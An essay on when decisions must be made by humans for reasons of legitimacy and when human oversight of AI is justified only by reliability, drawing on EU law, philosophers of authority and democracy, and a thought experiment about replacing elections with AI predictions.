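# Which decisions must stay with humans, and which need only human oversight of AI

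## Two reasons for requiring a human

People who worry about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions often ask that a human stay involved, but they can mean two different things by this. The difference is probably easiest to see by comparing a vote with a prescription.

In an election, voters mark ballots and officials count them. Suppose a program had read one voter's messages for ten years and could identify her preferred candidate more reliably than she could when tired. Most people would still object if the electoral office let the program vote for her and told her afterwards. They would object mainly because the vote is hers to cast, not because the program might make a mistake. A neighbour who follows politics more closely than she does has no more right to cast it than the program has.

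A hospital might use software to propose a drug and a dose, and have a doctor check the proposal before the patient gets anything. The check is needed because software sometimes misses an allergy or reads a weight in pounds as kilograms. Patients mostly don't mind who catches the mistake. A pharmacist could check instead, and if a second program caught more mistakes than the doctor, most of the reason for having the doctor check would be gone.

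We require a human in the polling booth because the decision belongs to the voter, and in the hospital because we expect human involvement to reduce errors.

### Decision, legitimacy, reliability, oversight

A *decision* here is an outcome that takes effect on somebody, such as the refusal of a loan. Advice that a person is free to ignore is not yet a decision.

*Legitimacy* is the right of a person or body to make a decision that binds others, whether or not the decision is correct. A town council's vote on where to build a bridge is binding even if the site is bad, and an engineer who knows a better site can only recommend it.

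*Reliability* is how often a system decides correctly in stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the rate, because a single overall figure can hide frequent errors in a small group. For example, a dosing program could be right for nearly every adult but wrong for many premature babies.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a working definition of *oversight* as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system, and intervene when necessary, to mitigate the risks of using it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight in this sense is a means to an end, and a fallible one, since they warn that overseers miss wrong outputs and sometimes introduce inaccuracies and biases. Their list of harms includes unfair and degrading outcomes, so these can count as errors along with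 inaccurate outputs.

*Reliability-based oversight* is a human check justified only by the system's errors, so it loses its justification once those errors become rare enough. A *non-delegable decision* is one that a human must make for reasons that would remain even if the system never erred. People dispute whether any decision is non-delegable, but voting is a plausible candidate.

### In the loop and on the loop

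Engineers and lawyers usually describe human involvement with the spatial metaphors "in the loop" and "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by cause and effect instead. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution, and on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, change or override them. They compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

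A benefits office might use software to draft letters that stop people's payments. Under an approval requirement, no letter goes out until a caseworker clicks "approve". Under a veto window, every letter goes out at five o'clock unless the caseworker stops it. On an ordinary day, both arrangements might send the same letters. If the caseworker is ill, no letters go out under the approval requirement, but all of them go out under the veto window. Baum and Laux argue, convincingly, that the human's role differs in kind between the two, although an older, influential scale of automation treats them as adjacent levels, five and six, with the machine having slightly more authority at level six.

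Under this definition, a mandatory sign-off puts the human in the loop even if signing has become routine. A supervisor on the loop who watches a decision without intervening makes no causal difference to it, but Baum and Laux still give the watching some credit because the supervisor would have stopped a bad output.

People on the loop can set limits before the system runs, intervene while a decision is pending, or review logs afterwards. Only intervention while the decision is pending can change that particular decision. A claimant who loses a payment in March gets no direct help from a June audit that adjusts the software for future claimants.

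The label also depends on the decision, so saying that a product "has a human in the loop" explains very little unless the decision is named. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, but can at most adjust the settings for emergency braking in advance.

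Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee a human much influence. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort set-ups by how much the human can contribute to the result. In their example, a route planner can show a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver through repeated questions and answers. They call the accept-or-reject version "trivial monitoring" and class it as on the loop, because the human can affect the result only by halting the process.

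Baum and Laux would count the same person as in the loop if nothing could happen without that person's acceptance. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for the benefits office, where the caseworker who must click "approve" controls whether a letter goes out but not what it says. If she clicks without forming her own judgment, her review is nominal, because she provides no check even though she is in the loop by any causal definition.

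Even a reviewer who does think about each case may not be thinking independently. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a computer's risk score against her own reading of the case with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an AI-generated overlay. Both are in the loop, but the surgeon could not form the same judgment without the system and is therefore a poor independent check on the overlay.

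Baum and Laux present their taxonomy as primarily descriptive, and it would be a mistake to treat "in the loop" as the higher grade of protection. Describing the voter's and the doctor's positions does not settle which position either of them should have.

### Choosing among three arrangements

Anyone who has to decide how to use an AI system for some task faces a choice among three arrangements:

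1. A human decides, with or without AI advice.
2. The system decides under human oversight.
3. The system decides alone.

On paper, an approval requirement belongs under the first arrangement, because nothing happens until the human acts. If the review is only nominal, the requirement becomes the third arrangement in practice. A veto window belongs under the second.

The best arrangement depends partly on how reliable the software is. While the dosing software is poor, the hospital does best to let the doctor decide and treat the software's output as a suggestion. As the software improves, the doctor's check catches fewer mistakes but takes just as long. The doctor will also occasionally replace a correct dose with a wrong one (a *false override*). At some point the check may do more harm than good. That point depends on the software's error rate and on how well the doctor can tell correct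 doses from wrong ones, and it can differ between adults and premature babies on the same ward. A new drug or an unfamiliar group of patients can make the check worthwhile again.

Legitimacy, if it applies, rules out some arrangements whatever their benefits. If the right to cast a vote belongs to the voter, the electoral office may not let an AI system cast it, however accurate it is and even if a human supervises it. The voter may still be free to ask a chatbot about the candidates first.

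The constraint also tends to require a particular person or body, whereas reliability-based oversight only requires someone competent. For example, a rule that "a human" must cast the vote would fail to serve its purpose if an election official could cast it instead of the voter.

Mistaking either reason for the other does harm. Someone who treats a legitimacy objection as a reliability objection will think that a good enough test result settles who should decide. Someone who makes the opposite mistake will insist on principle that a doctor sign every prescription, long after the requirement has started to harm patients.

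### The perfect-system test

We can usually tell the two reasons apart by asking whether the objection to letting the system decide would remain if the system were at least as accurate as the best human in every condition. This is the *perfect-system test*. Such accuracy would remove the worry about missed allergies but not the objection to the voting program.

The supposition is deliberately generous, because "every condition" includes rare cases, bad data and people trying to fool the system. An objection that fails the test may therefore still be an excellent objection to the system a hospital can buy today. Nor is an objection necessarily good because it survives, since people who think a more accurate decision is all anyone is owed would call every surviving objection a mistake.

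The test needs care because the arrangement a rule requires does not reveal the reason for the rule. Lawmakers can require human approval for reliability alone, even though it looks like respect for somebody's right to decide. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is an example. Under the text as amended to July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 14*), organisations that use remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks, and nothing in it suggests that identifying a face should be reserved for humans. Lawmakers also allowed an exemption for police, migration, border control and asylum uses where the double check is considered disproportionate under Union or national law, so the check looks like a safety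 measure.

The other difficulty is that both reasons can apply to the same decision. Suppose a judge decides on parole with the help of a score that predicts reoffending. A prisoner might complain that the score is often wrong for people with her history. She might also complain that a judge, not software, should decide whether she goes free. A more accurate score would weaken only the first complaint. Both reasons probably apply to the prescription too, since some patients want a doctor who will take responsibility for the choice. So it is better to apply the test to each objection separately than to the decision as a whole.

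### How two European rules differ

Two EU laws require human involvement in different ways. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since 25 May 2018, according to Clarip's *GDPR Article 22 (Full Text)*. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

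Article 22 of the GDPR has no exception for accurate systems. A lender whose software never made a mistake would still need one of three grounds: the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, ties the rule to human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". That reason would apply even to a system that never erred. However, the exceptions mean that these decisions don't have to stay with humans. A borrower can consent to a fully automated decision, whereas voters are not allowed to delegate their vote to a program even if they consent.

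The wording of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a compromise text from April 2026, which keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The text also clarifies that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if it is not the only possible way to decide. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, when the European Parliament had yet to settle its own.

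Article 14 of the AI Act is much closer to pure reliability-based oversight. It requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads this as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. That seems right for the article in general, though not for the double check on biometric matches.

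Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit, education and the administration of justice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

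Baum and Laux think a well-run arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the human in the loop that Article 22 seems to require, because a perfunctory signature can satisfy the wording of Article 22. Their argument is persuasive about catching errors, but it is a much weaker answer to a person who objects that a machine decided her case at all, because her objection still applies if a well-trained supervisor could have intervened but never opened her file.

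## Whether a more accurate decision is all that anyone is owed

Suppose a program refuses a woman's claim, the refusal is correct, and a human official would have been more likely to get it wrong. She might still object that a machine decided her case. Some people think she has no grounds for complaint, because the state owed her only a correct decision and gave her one. If they are right about every decision, then no decision has to stay with humans, and human oversight should be required only where it makes decisions more reliable.

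### Huq's search for a justification

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gives the most thorough defence of something close to the view that a more accurate decision is all that anyone is owed. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines the possible grounds for such a right and finds that none of them justifies it in general. The paper covers only decisions in which the state gives individuals benefits or imposes burdens on them, and it assumes that officials make these decisions in large numbers, with enough past data for software to learn from. Welfare and bail decisions fit that description, but many of the questions that courts settle at trial do not.

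Humans choose the goal and the training data of every such system, so in one sense every machine decision involves people. Huq concludes that a right to a human decision is meaningful only if it is a right to human judgment after the system has classified a particular person. He then asks why the timing should matter so much.

For tasks that both humans and machines can do, Huq thinks the evidence often suggests that machines make fewer mistakes, which weakens one possible argument for leaving decisions to humans. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine-led decisions could cut reoffending among released defendants from 20% to 10%, though he notes that some researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. Errors may also fall more heavily on one race than another, but Huq treats that as a separate problem of equality, since a less accurate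 human can spread mistakes just as unfairly.

Another answer is that people want to take part in decisions about themselves, even when taking part won't change the result. Huq doubts that the law puts much weight on personal participation for its own sake, because most criminal defendants participate through a lawyer. He also questions whether human officials treat people with more dignity than a program would. A welfare claimant may have to lay out her failings to a stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her, and a program would spare her that. If she still wants a person to decide, he suspects this is little more than an "aesthetic preference", which her children may not share. She might be hoping for mercy, which nobody has a right to.

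The harder case for Huq involves information that only the person affected can supply. He takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance. No one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq replies to this argument for human review that we should judge review by all its results, not only by the case we hear about. Reviewers would also reverse correct refusals. He imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", who appeal without a good claim, and whom a reviewer has no easy way to tell from the Catherines. Wealth may be a better predictor than merit of who appeals. Studies found that when probation officers overrode risk scores, the predictions became less accurate. If the data leave out something relevant, a review helps only Catherine Taylor, while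 correcting the system helps everyone in her position.

That is a good argument against assuming that review reduces errors, but it is less convincing in Taylor's case. The probation studies concern predictions, which officers are bad at improving. Checking whether a record belongs to the right woman is much easier, and a reviewer might do it well.

Huq also disputes the view that the state must give reasons when it decides against someone. He argues that the state often gives none, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that the designers of a system have already built their reasons into it.

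Others object that software judges people by group statistics instead of as individuals. Huq accepts part of this, and gives the example of a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who sees that the screen is blue has evidence that depends on its actual colour, while someone who knows only the nine-tenths figure would believe it was blue whatever its colour. A court assigning blame for a past act has reason to want evidence that depends on what the defendant did, because punishing people on group statistics doesn't deter anyone. But Huq argues that deterrence is the state's interest and not the defendant's, and that governments currently use machine learning mostly to make predictions. He dismisses the defendant's interest too quickly, since she surely has a complaint of her own if a court punishes her for what people like her usually do. Still, a machine with evidence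 about her in particular would meet that complaint.

Finally, human decisions might benefit society as a whole. They can slow the use of state power, limit the advantage of organisations that hold a lot of data, and leave room for legal rules to develop. Huq shares some of these concerns, but thinks audits or direct limits on concentrated power would address them better than a right that scattered individuals may or may not use.

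Huq admits an important gap in his argument in a footnote. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan connects participation with the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance. If Allan means that a state is legitimate only when people take part personally in its legal processes, Huq says he cannot fully respond, because he offers no complete theory of the state's legitimacy. He says only that he doesn't find the idea compelling as a general matter. But the case for making some decisions non-delegable is supposed to rest on legitimacy. His arguments therefore count heavily against a general right to a human decision, but much less against a short list of decisions that belong to particular people.

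### A right to a better decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the detail to later work. Taylor would have a complaint under this right if the system that flagged her was badly made, but not merely because it got her case wrong. Huq compares this to criminal trials, where we tolerate some wrongful convictions because guilt only has to be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

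Huq would keep machines away from decisions for which there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, and from decisions with an ethical element. He bases the ethical exception on what the technology can do, writing in 2020 that he saw no prospect of machines making ethical decisions effectively in the foreseeable future. Under the perfect-system test, this exception would disappear once a machine judged ethical questions as well as the best human.

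Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports Huq's conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He adds that people often like having no human involved. eBay settles some disputes automatically, and customers who have used the tool are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Meanwhile, people who bring claims to government agencies can wait years for a human decision. Coglianese expects that people may eventually call for a right to a machine decision instead of a human one. The eBay example does show that the wish for human contact is far from universal, but it is a weak guide to what a government owes people, because a benefits claimant can't go elsewhere as an unhappy customer can.

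The legal scholar Lobel (2024) has already made the call that Coglianese predicts. *Automation Rights* argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people, and would have the law forbid human intervention in some circumstances. If the same reasoning were taken further, AI would make most high-stakes decisions.

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that adding a more accurate system often leads to worse outcomes overall, because of problems with human oversight and accountability. On this view, even someone who cares only about results should compare whole arrangements, including the people in them, and not just the software's accuracy with the human's. Lobel and Huq could accept that without giving up anything important. Buijsman also defends procedural reasons, which concern people's autonomy and their ability to argue their own case, and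 which better outcomes alone would not address.

### When deciding for oneself matters more

Huq offers no full theory of legitimacy, but the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when one person has authority over another. It has two conditions that matter here.

The first, which Raz called the normal justification thesis, is that people would conform better to the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Suppose a food safety agency bans a preservative. Parents already have a reason to keep harmful food from their children, and most will do so better by obeying the ban than by reading up on toxicology. The ban then replaces their own weighing of the evidence. This kind of authority depends on the subject and the person. The agency has no such authority over what the family cooks, and it may have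 none over a toxicologist who knows more about preservatives than its staff.

This condition doesn't mention humans. If a program judged preservatives better than the agency did, parents would do best to follow the program, so AI systems could gain authority under this condition in one area after another as they improved. Critics of Raz think this makes authority too easy to acquire, because it would seem to let the engineer with the better bridge site give the town council orders.

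Raz's second condition, the independence condition, limits the first to matters where conforming to the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing whom to marry is probably not such a matter. A matchmaking program might pick better spouses than people pick for themselves, but most of us would still think that people should make the choice, even if they sometimes choose badly. Voting is another plausible exception, partly because a vote is each citizen's equal share of political authority.

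This exception applies to a bossy parent as much as to a program, so it isn't specific to machines. It also protects only people who would otherwise decide for themselves. A defendant doesn't choose her own sentence, whether a judge or a machine decides it, so the importance of deciding for oneself gives her no obvious claim to a judge. One could perhaps extend Raz's idea to a community that wants to judge its own members, and some defenders of juries add that those who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. But requiring a human for ordinary rulings by professional officials needs a different argument.

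### Someone to bear the weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that some high-stakes decisions require a human even if an AI system would always reach the same conclusions as human experts. Her argument applies mainly where a relationship already creates duties, as between a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient.

A person facing life in prison has a claim to what another philosopher, Stephen Darwall, called recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply as moral agents. Susienka thinks a court shows this respect only if somebody takes responsibility for applying the judgment to this particular defendant and understands what it will do to her life. This is what "bearing the moral weight" means. An official who reads out a system's result without endorsing it doesn't bear the weight. Software can't bear it either, in Susienka's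 view, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Even if a future system could bear it, the system would lack the obligations that people have to one another.

Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions degrade their own dignity. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person has a reason to ask whether the law is too harsh. If nobody has to do this any more, citizens may gradually stop feeling responsible for their laws. This prediction rests more on the philosopher John Dewey's account of democracy than on observation of places that have handed over such decisions.

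The argument about respect also implies a demanding standard for human decision-makers. A magistrate who gets through dozens of cases in a morning can't bear much of the weight of each decision. Huq's example of the hurried official is one of the harder challenges to the argument, though Susienka mistakenly lists Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision. The most consistent response would be that the hurried official wrongs people too, so the state owes them an attentive human. That is plausible, but it would mean that much of what courts and welfare offices do today wrongs people, as does nominal human review of AI decisions.

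Insisting on human decisions can also lead to more errors. Suppose judges wrongly jail ten people in every thousand and an AI system would wrongly jail two. Keeping the judges would then send eight more people to jail by mistake so that all thousand could have a human decision. It would be hard to convince those eight that the court had shown them greater respect. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and doesn't want to prevent people from having an AI judge if they prefer one, for instance because human courts have been biased against them. These concessions are sensible, but they leave defendants with a claim to a human judge that they can waive and that other considerations can outweigh, which is considerably weaker than the rule against delegating a vote.

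### Someone to answer for it

Zeynep Engin and sixteen co-authors defend a firmer limit, for decisions by governments. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, describe a "non-delegable core" of decisions that algorithmic systems cannot legitimately make, however capable they become. A decision belongs to the core if it does any of the following:

- determines fundamental rights
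- exercises coercive power
- has irreversible consequences
- requires moral judgment in context that nobody can fully specify in advance.

A human must take part in making these decisions, not just supervise from a distance or review the output later.

Engin and colleagues name as a predecessor the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. A machine that decided as wisely as the wisest human would somewhat weaken that argument. They try to avoid this problem by relying on accountability instead of the quality of the output. People can log and audit what a system does, but they can't hold it responsible the way they can hold an official responsible, by sanctioning her or removing her from office.

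Engin and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that humans write the framework within which a system works, so its decisions may already count as human ones. The researchers answer that core decisions are those for which no prior specification is adequate, so the people who wrote the framework haven't decided the unforeseen case. The second objection is that another AI system could oversee the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person who can take responsibility. The third, which they take most seriously, is that good software can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. They concede this, but say that it improves what the system does without changing who answers for it.

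The answer about unforeseen cases works only for the last item on the list. A legislature can specify speeding fines completely, down to the amount for each speed, but a fine is still an exercise of coercive power. Taken literally, the criteria would require a human to decide every automatic speeding fine, which seems far too strict.

Engin and colleagues also describe a difficulty for their own proposal. As a system gets better, people have less basis for second-guessing it and feel more pressure to defer. The paper concludes that institutions must be designed to keep human authority present regardless. But if the official rarely has a good reason to disagree with the system, it is unclear what keeping her authority present would involve. The paper leaves the details to particular fields.

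### Whether a minister can answer for a system

Even if only humans can answer for the use of government power, it doesn't follow that a human must make each decision. Engin and colleagues themselves describe the traditional arrangement, in which a minister bears responsibility for every decision under her authority, answers to parliament and can lose her post. A welfare minister never sees most of the claims her department refuses, but she still answers for those refusals and for the mistakes of officials she has never met. If she replaces those officials with an AI system, parliament can still question her about its refusals and remove her.

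Engin and colleagues would reply that a department has a chain of identifiable people, whereas responsibility for an AI system can be spread among designers, buyers, operators and overseers who all blame someone else. A government may also run the system on infrastructure it doesn't control. Engin and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

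These are serious problems, but better laws could fix most of them. Parliament could make the minister responsible for every output, stop her from blaming a supplier, and forbid her to use a system she can't inspect and withdraw. Robodebt is good evidence of what happens without such rules, but it isn't evidence that they would fail.

Even under such rules, replacing caseworkers with software would remove people who can refuse an unlawful instruction, or testify afterwards about what their superiors told them to do. A minister who governs through software needs the cooperation of far fewer people. This objection still applies to a more accurate system if accuracy means carrying out the policy as written, because the system could carry out an unjust policy perfectly. But it supports keeping enough people in the administration who are able to refuse, which doesn't require having one present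 at every decision.

Engin and colleagues come close to accepting this. For content moderation, where the harm may come from the pattern of millions of decisions, they ask for continuous monitoring and correction rather than a human in each case. If monitoring is enough for accountability there, it is hard to see why a minister who monitors and corrects a benefits system has failed to answer for it. They might reply that a benefits decision matters more to the individual. That may be true, but their argument would then depend on what the state owes that individual, as Susienka's does, and not on accountability alone.

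### Jobs that the public would keep human

Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley put something like the perfect-system test to the public. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than humans. The share of occupations they supported automating rose from 30% to 58%.

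Another 12% of occupations stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant, according to the researchers' abstract, as reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and administrative law judges and hearing officers 5.62, compared with 2.17 for file clerks.

So much of the resistance was about performance, as Huq would expect. The high score for hearing officers fits Susienka's view that people want a human to judge them. But athletes scored 5.52, and they don't make decisions that bind other people. People presumably want humans in a race because they came to watch human effort. Moral repugnance therefore covers much more than worries about legitimacy. The scores for individual occupations are rough, since 23,570 ratings across 940 occupations average about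 25 each.

*People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (SUFE Academic Newsletter, 2026) reports that the sample matched US adults on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. It also quotes Riley's warning that the answers were hypothetical and that people may feel less comfortable once automation happens.

Public opinion matters for practical reasons. Huq cites research finding that people comply with the law more readily after an official has listened to them, though other researchers have challenged this finding. But a survey can't settle what the state owes someone. A majority that likes AI judges can't waive any right a defendant has to a human judge, and widespread disgust at AI judges doesn't create such a right.

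Treating public opinion as decisive also gives strange results. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. Together with the American survey, that would suggest that sport needs humans more than lawmaking does. A public preference for human decisions can also do harm. Huq describes how, in 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices under pressure from the community. It then found far fewer bad pipes per attempt. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust the city, but accuracy does seem to be what matters in deciding where to dig for a bad pipe.

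## Elections

Huq's arguments allow for a short list of decisions that belong to particular people, and voting probably has the strongest claim to be on it. But an election consists of several acts, and the case for requiring a human differs from one to the next. Voters choose a candidate and cast their ballots, officials count the ballots and certify the result, and the winner takes office.

The choice of candidate is the easiest decision to settle. A voter may ask a chatbot whom to vote for and follow its answer without thinking further, just as people have always followed a spouse or a newspaper. No official could stop her, because no official can know how she made up her mind. If millions of people relied on one chatbot, its maker would gain a lot of influence, so it matters how the chatbot answers political questions. But each voter could still change her mind before marking the ballot.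 Whether another person or an AI may cast her vote for her is harder to settle.

### An election by prediction

Suppose a country cancels polling day, and its electoral office instead counts an AI system's predictions of how each citizen would have voted. The system predicts 99% of votes correctly and is equally likely to be wrong about supporters of either candidate.

Suppose 520,000 of a million voters prefer candidate A and 480,000 prefer candidate B. The system misreads 1% of each group, so it counts 5,200 of A's supporters for B and 4,800 of B's for A. A's total is then 520,000 − 5,200 + 4,800 = 519,600, and a true result of 52% to 48% becomes 51.96% to 48.04%.

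Most of the errors cancel out. They cut A's lead by 2%, from 4 percentage points to 3.92, and would cut any other lead by the same proportion. If the errors are independent, chance will typically move A's total by only about a hundred votes. The wrong candidate could realistically win only if the true margin were a few hundred votes or less. Ordinary elections have errors too, since some voters accidentally spoil their ballots and some officials miscount.

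Anyone who cares only about getting the right winner has almost nothing to complain about. The 10,000 people whom the system misread do have a complaint. A perfect system would misread no one, but most people would still say that no election had taken place.

The remaining objection to replacing an election with a prediction of its result is that nobody has chosen the government. The winner gains the right to govern only when people actually vote, however accurate the prediction is. In the same way, two people are not married until they say "I do", even if the registrar knows for certain that they would.

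The best reason to hold an election whose result an AI could predict perfectly is that voting gives people control. A sceptic might call such an election only a ceremony, because the same person takes office either way. On polling day, though, a voter can stay at home, or vote contrary to everything in her record because of something she thought of that morning. A perfect system would foresee this, but its prediction would take effect whether or not she agreed with it.

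The electoral office could let her look up her predicted vote and correct it. She would then be on the loop for her own vote, and any correction would be a real vote. But people who never opened the letter would count as having voted, although many had not made up their minds. People who no longer have to vote also have less reason to make up their minds, so over time the system would have less to predict.

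### An equal say

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that having a say in government matters apart from its results. He starts from the idea that everyone's interests are equally important. People live under the same laws but have different interests in them, and they disagree about which laws would treat everyone equally. They are also fallible and tend to see the question from their own positions.

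Christiano argues that, under these conditions, the laws must treat people as equals in a way that people can see. If a small group makes the laws, everyone else has reason to suspect that the group has favoured its own interests, even if it has tried to be fair. They can also see that the state gives their judgment less weight. An equal say in making the laws is a form of equal treatment that people can recognise even when they disagree about the laws.

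This is a strong argument against a benevolent AI ruler. It applies less directly to the predicted election, which gives every citizen's preference the same weight. Christiano's defenders would have to reply that weighting preferences equally does not give citizens an equal say, because a citizen who only supplies data has no part in the decision. That reply seems right, though it relies on the point about control as well as on equality.

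In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that being correct does not by itself give anyone the authority to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He holds that political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every qualified point of view, which roughly means every reasonable one. Suppose somebody proposes to give educated people extra votes. Others can reasonably suspect that educated people, even if they do know more, share biases that no exam would reveal. Estlund thinks that any list of wise rulers would meet a similar objection.

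Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make correct decisions more often than chance would, and more often than the other arrangements that everyone could accept.

Estlund's requirement, like Raz's first condition, doesn't mention humans. A government run by AI would avoid ranking some citizens above others, but people could still reasonably object to the system's idea of a good decision or to the company that trained it. If nobody could reasonably reject a particular system, though, Estlund's requirement would allow that system to govern. The requirement is therefore a weaker permanent barrier to AI rule than Christiano's argument.

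### Power for whatever decides best

Some philosophers think political power should go to whatever method makes the best decisions. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. An ignorant majority imposes its mistakes on everyone, including those who voted the other way. Brennan uses this principle to defend giving more power to better-informed citizens, but it would equally support giving power to a sufficiently competent AI system.

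There are strong reasons to take this view seriously. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts' forecasts over many years and found that they often did no better than simple extrapolation. If an elected government would start a war that an AI system would avoid, giving everyone an equal say would lead to deaths that the AI system would have prevented.

One reply is that we can't identify the best decision until we know what we want. An AI system might forecast the effects of a carbon tax far better than any minister, but it would still need some way to weigh lower emissions against higher fuel bills, and voters disagree about that. The reply is weaker for aims that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding famine and war, because there people disagree mostly about means.

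The philosopher Innerarity (2023) takes the reply further in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, arguing that politics begins where the evidence cannot settle a question and people still have to decide. He thinks algorithms cannot handle such ambiguity, however far the technology develops, because they need clear categories. This describes older software much better than current language models, which routinely work with vague instructions and conflicting considerations. In any case, an objection based on what machines can't do would fail the perfect-system test.

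Innerarity has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the limits of machines. He accepts that democracies usually make better decisions than the alternatives, but says their ultimate legitimacy comes from popular authorisation. A government that decided well without authorisation would still lack that legitimacy, and so would the winner of the predicted election.

Elections also let people remove a government without violence. People who hand power to the best available method need to be able to notice when it is no longer the best and take the power back. A perfect system would never need removing, but the people it governed might never be able to know it was perfect. This argument for elections is about reliability, and it is probably the most important one for any system people could actually build.

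People who want more competent government can also get much of what they want without replacing elections. Legislators can consult an AI system, and may have a duty to do so if it is clearly better informed than they are. Many parliaments already let central banks set interest rates because they expect better results, but keep the power to change the banks' mandates.

### What proxy voting shows

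Under Germany's Federal Elections Act, each person may vote only once and only personally, and nobody may vote on another person's behalf. People can vote by post. A helper can mark the ballot for someone who cannot read or has a disability, but may give only technical help in expressing a decision the voter made herself. A program that picked the candidate would break this rule, even if the voter had asked it to.

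Other democracies are less strict. In the United Kingdom, a voter who can't get to the polling station, for instance because of work or illness, can appoint a proxy to vote on her behalf. Under rules introduced by the Elections Act 2022, a proxy can act for up to four people, of whom at most two can be voters who are neither living overseas nor serving in the armed forces. French voters can appoint a proxy without giving a reason. A French proxy can act for two people, but only one of them may have set up the arrangement in France.

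In both countries the voter can usually still vote in person if she gets there before her proxy. But the ballot is secret, so if she stays at home she can't check whether the proxy followed her instructions. She could also tell him to vote however he thinks best.

Proxy voting therefore shows that an election can be legitimate even if some voters don't mark their own ballots or choose the candidate themselves. But they must have authorised this, and in the predicted election the electoral office never asked anyone for authorisation.

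A voter could not appoint a program as a proxy, because both countries require the proxy to be a person with voting rights. This keeps the power to vote among citizens who will live under the result. Limits on how many people one proxy can vote for also stop anyone from collecting hundreds of votes. The British government defended its limit mainly as a protection against fraud, a concern about reliability. But the limit also serves equality, and it would apply even to a proxy who carried out the wishes of fifty people perfectly.

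### AI delegates

In a 2018 TED talk, the physicist César Hidalgo suggested giving each citizen a software agent that would vote on laws on their behalf, in place of elected representatives. Citizens would choose an agent from an open market, decide which data to give it, and either let it vote automatically or approve its votes first. Hidalgo wants to make direct democracy practical, since hardly anyone has time to read every bill.

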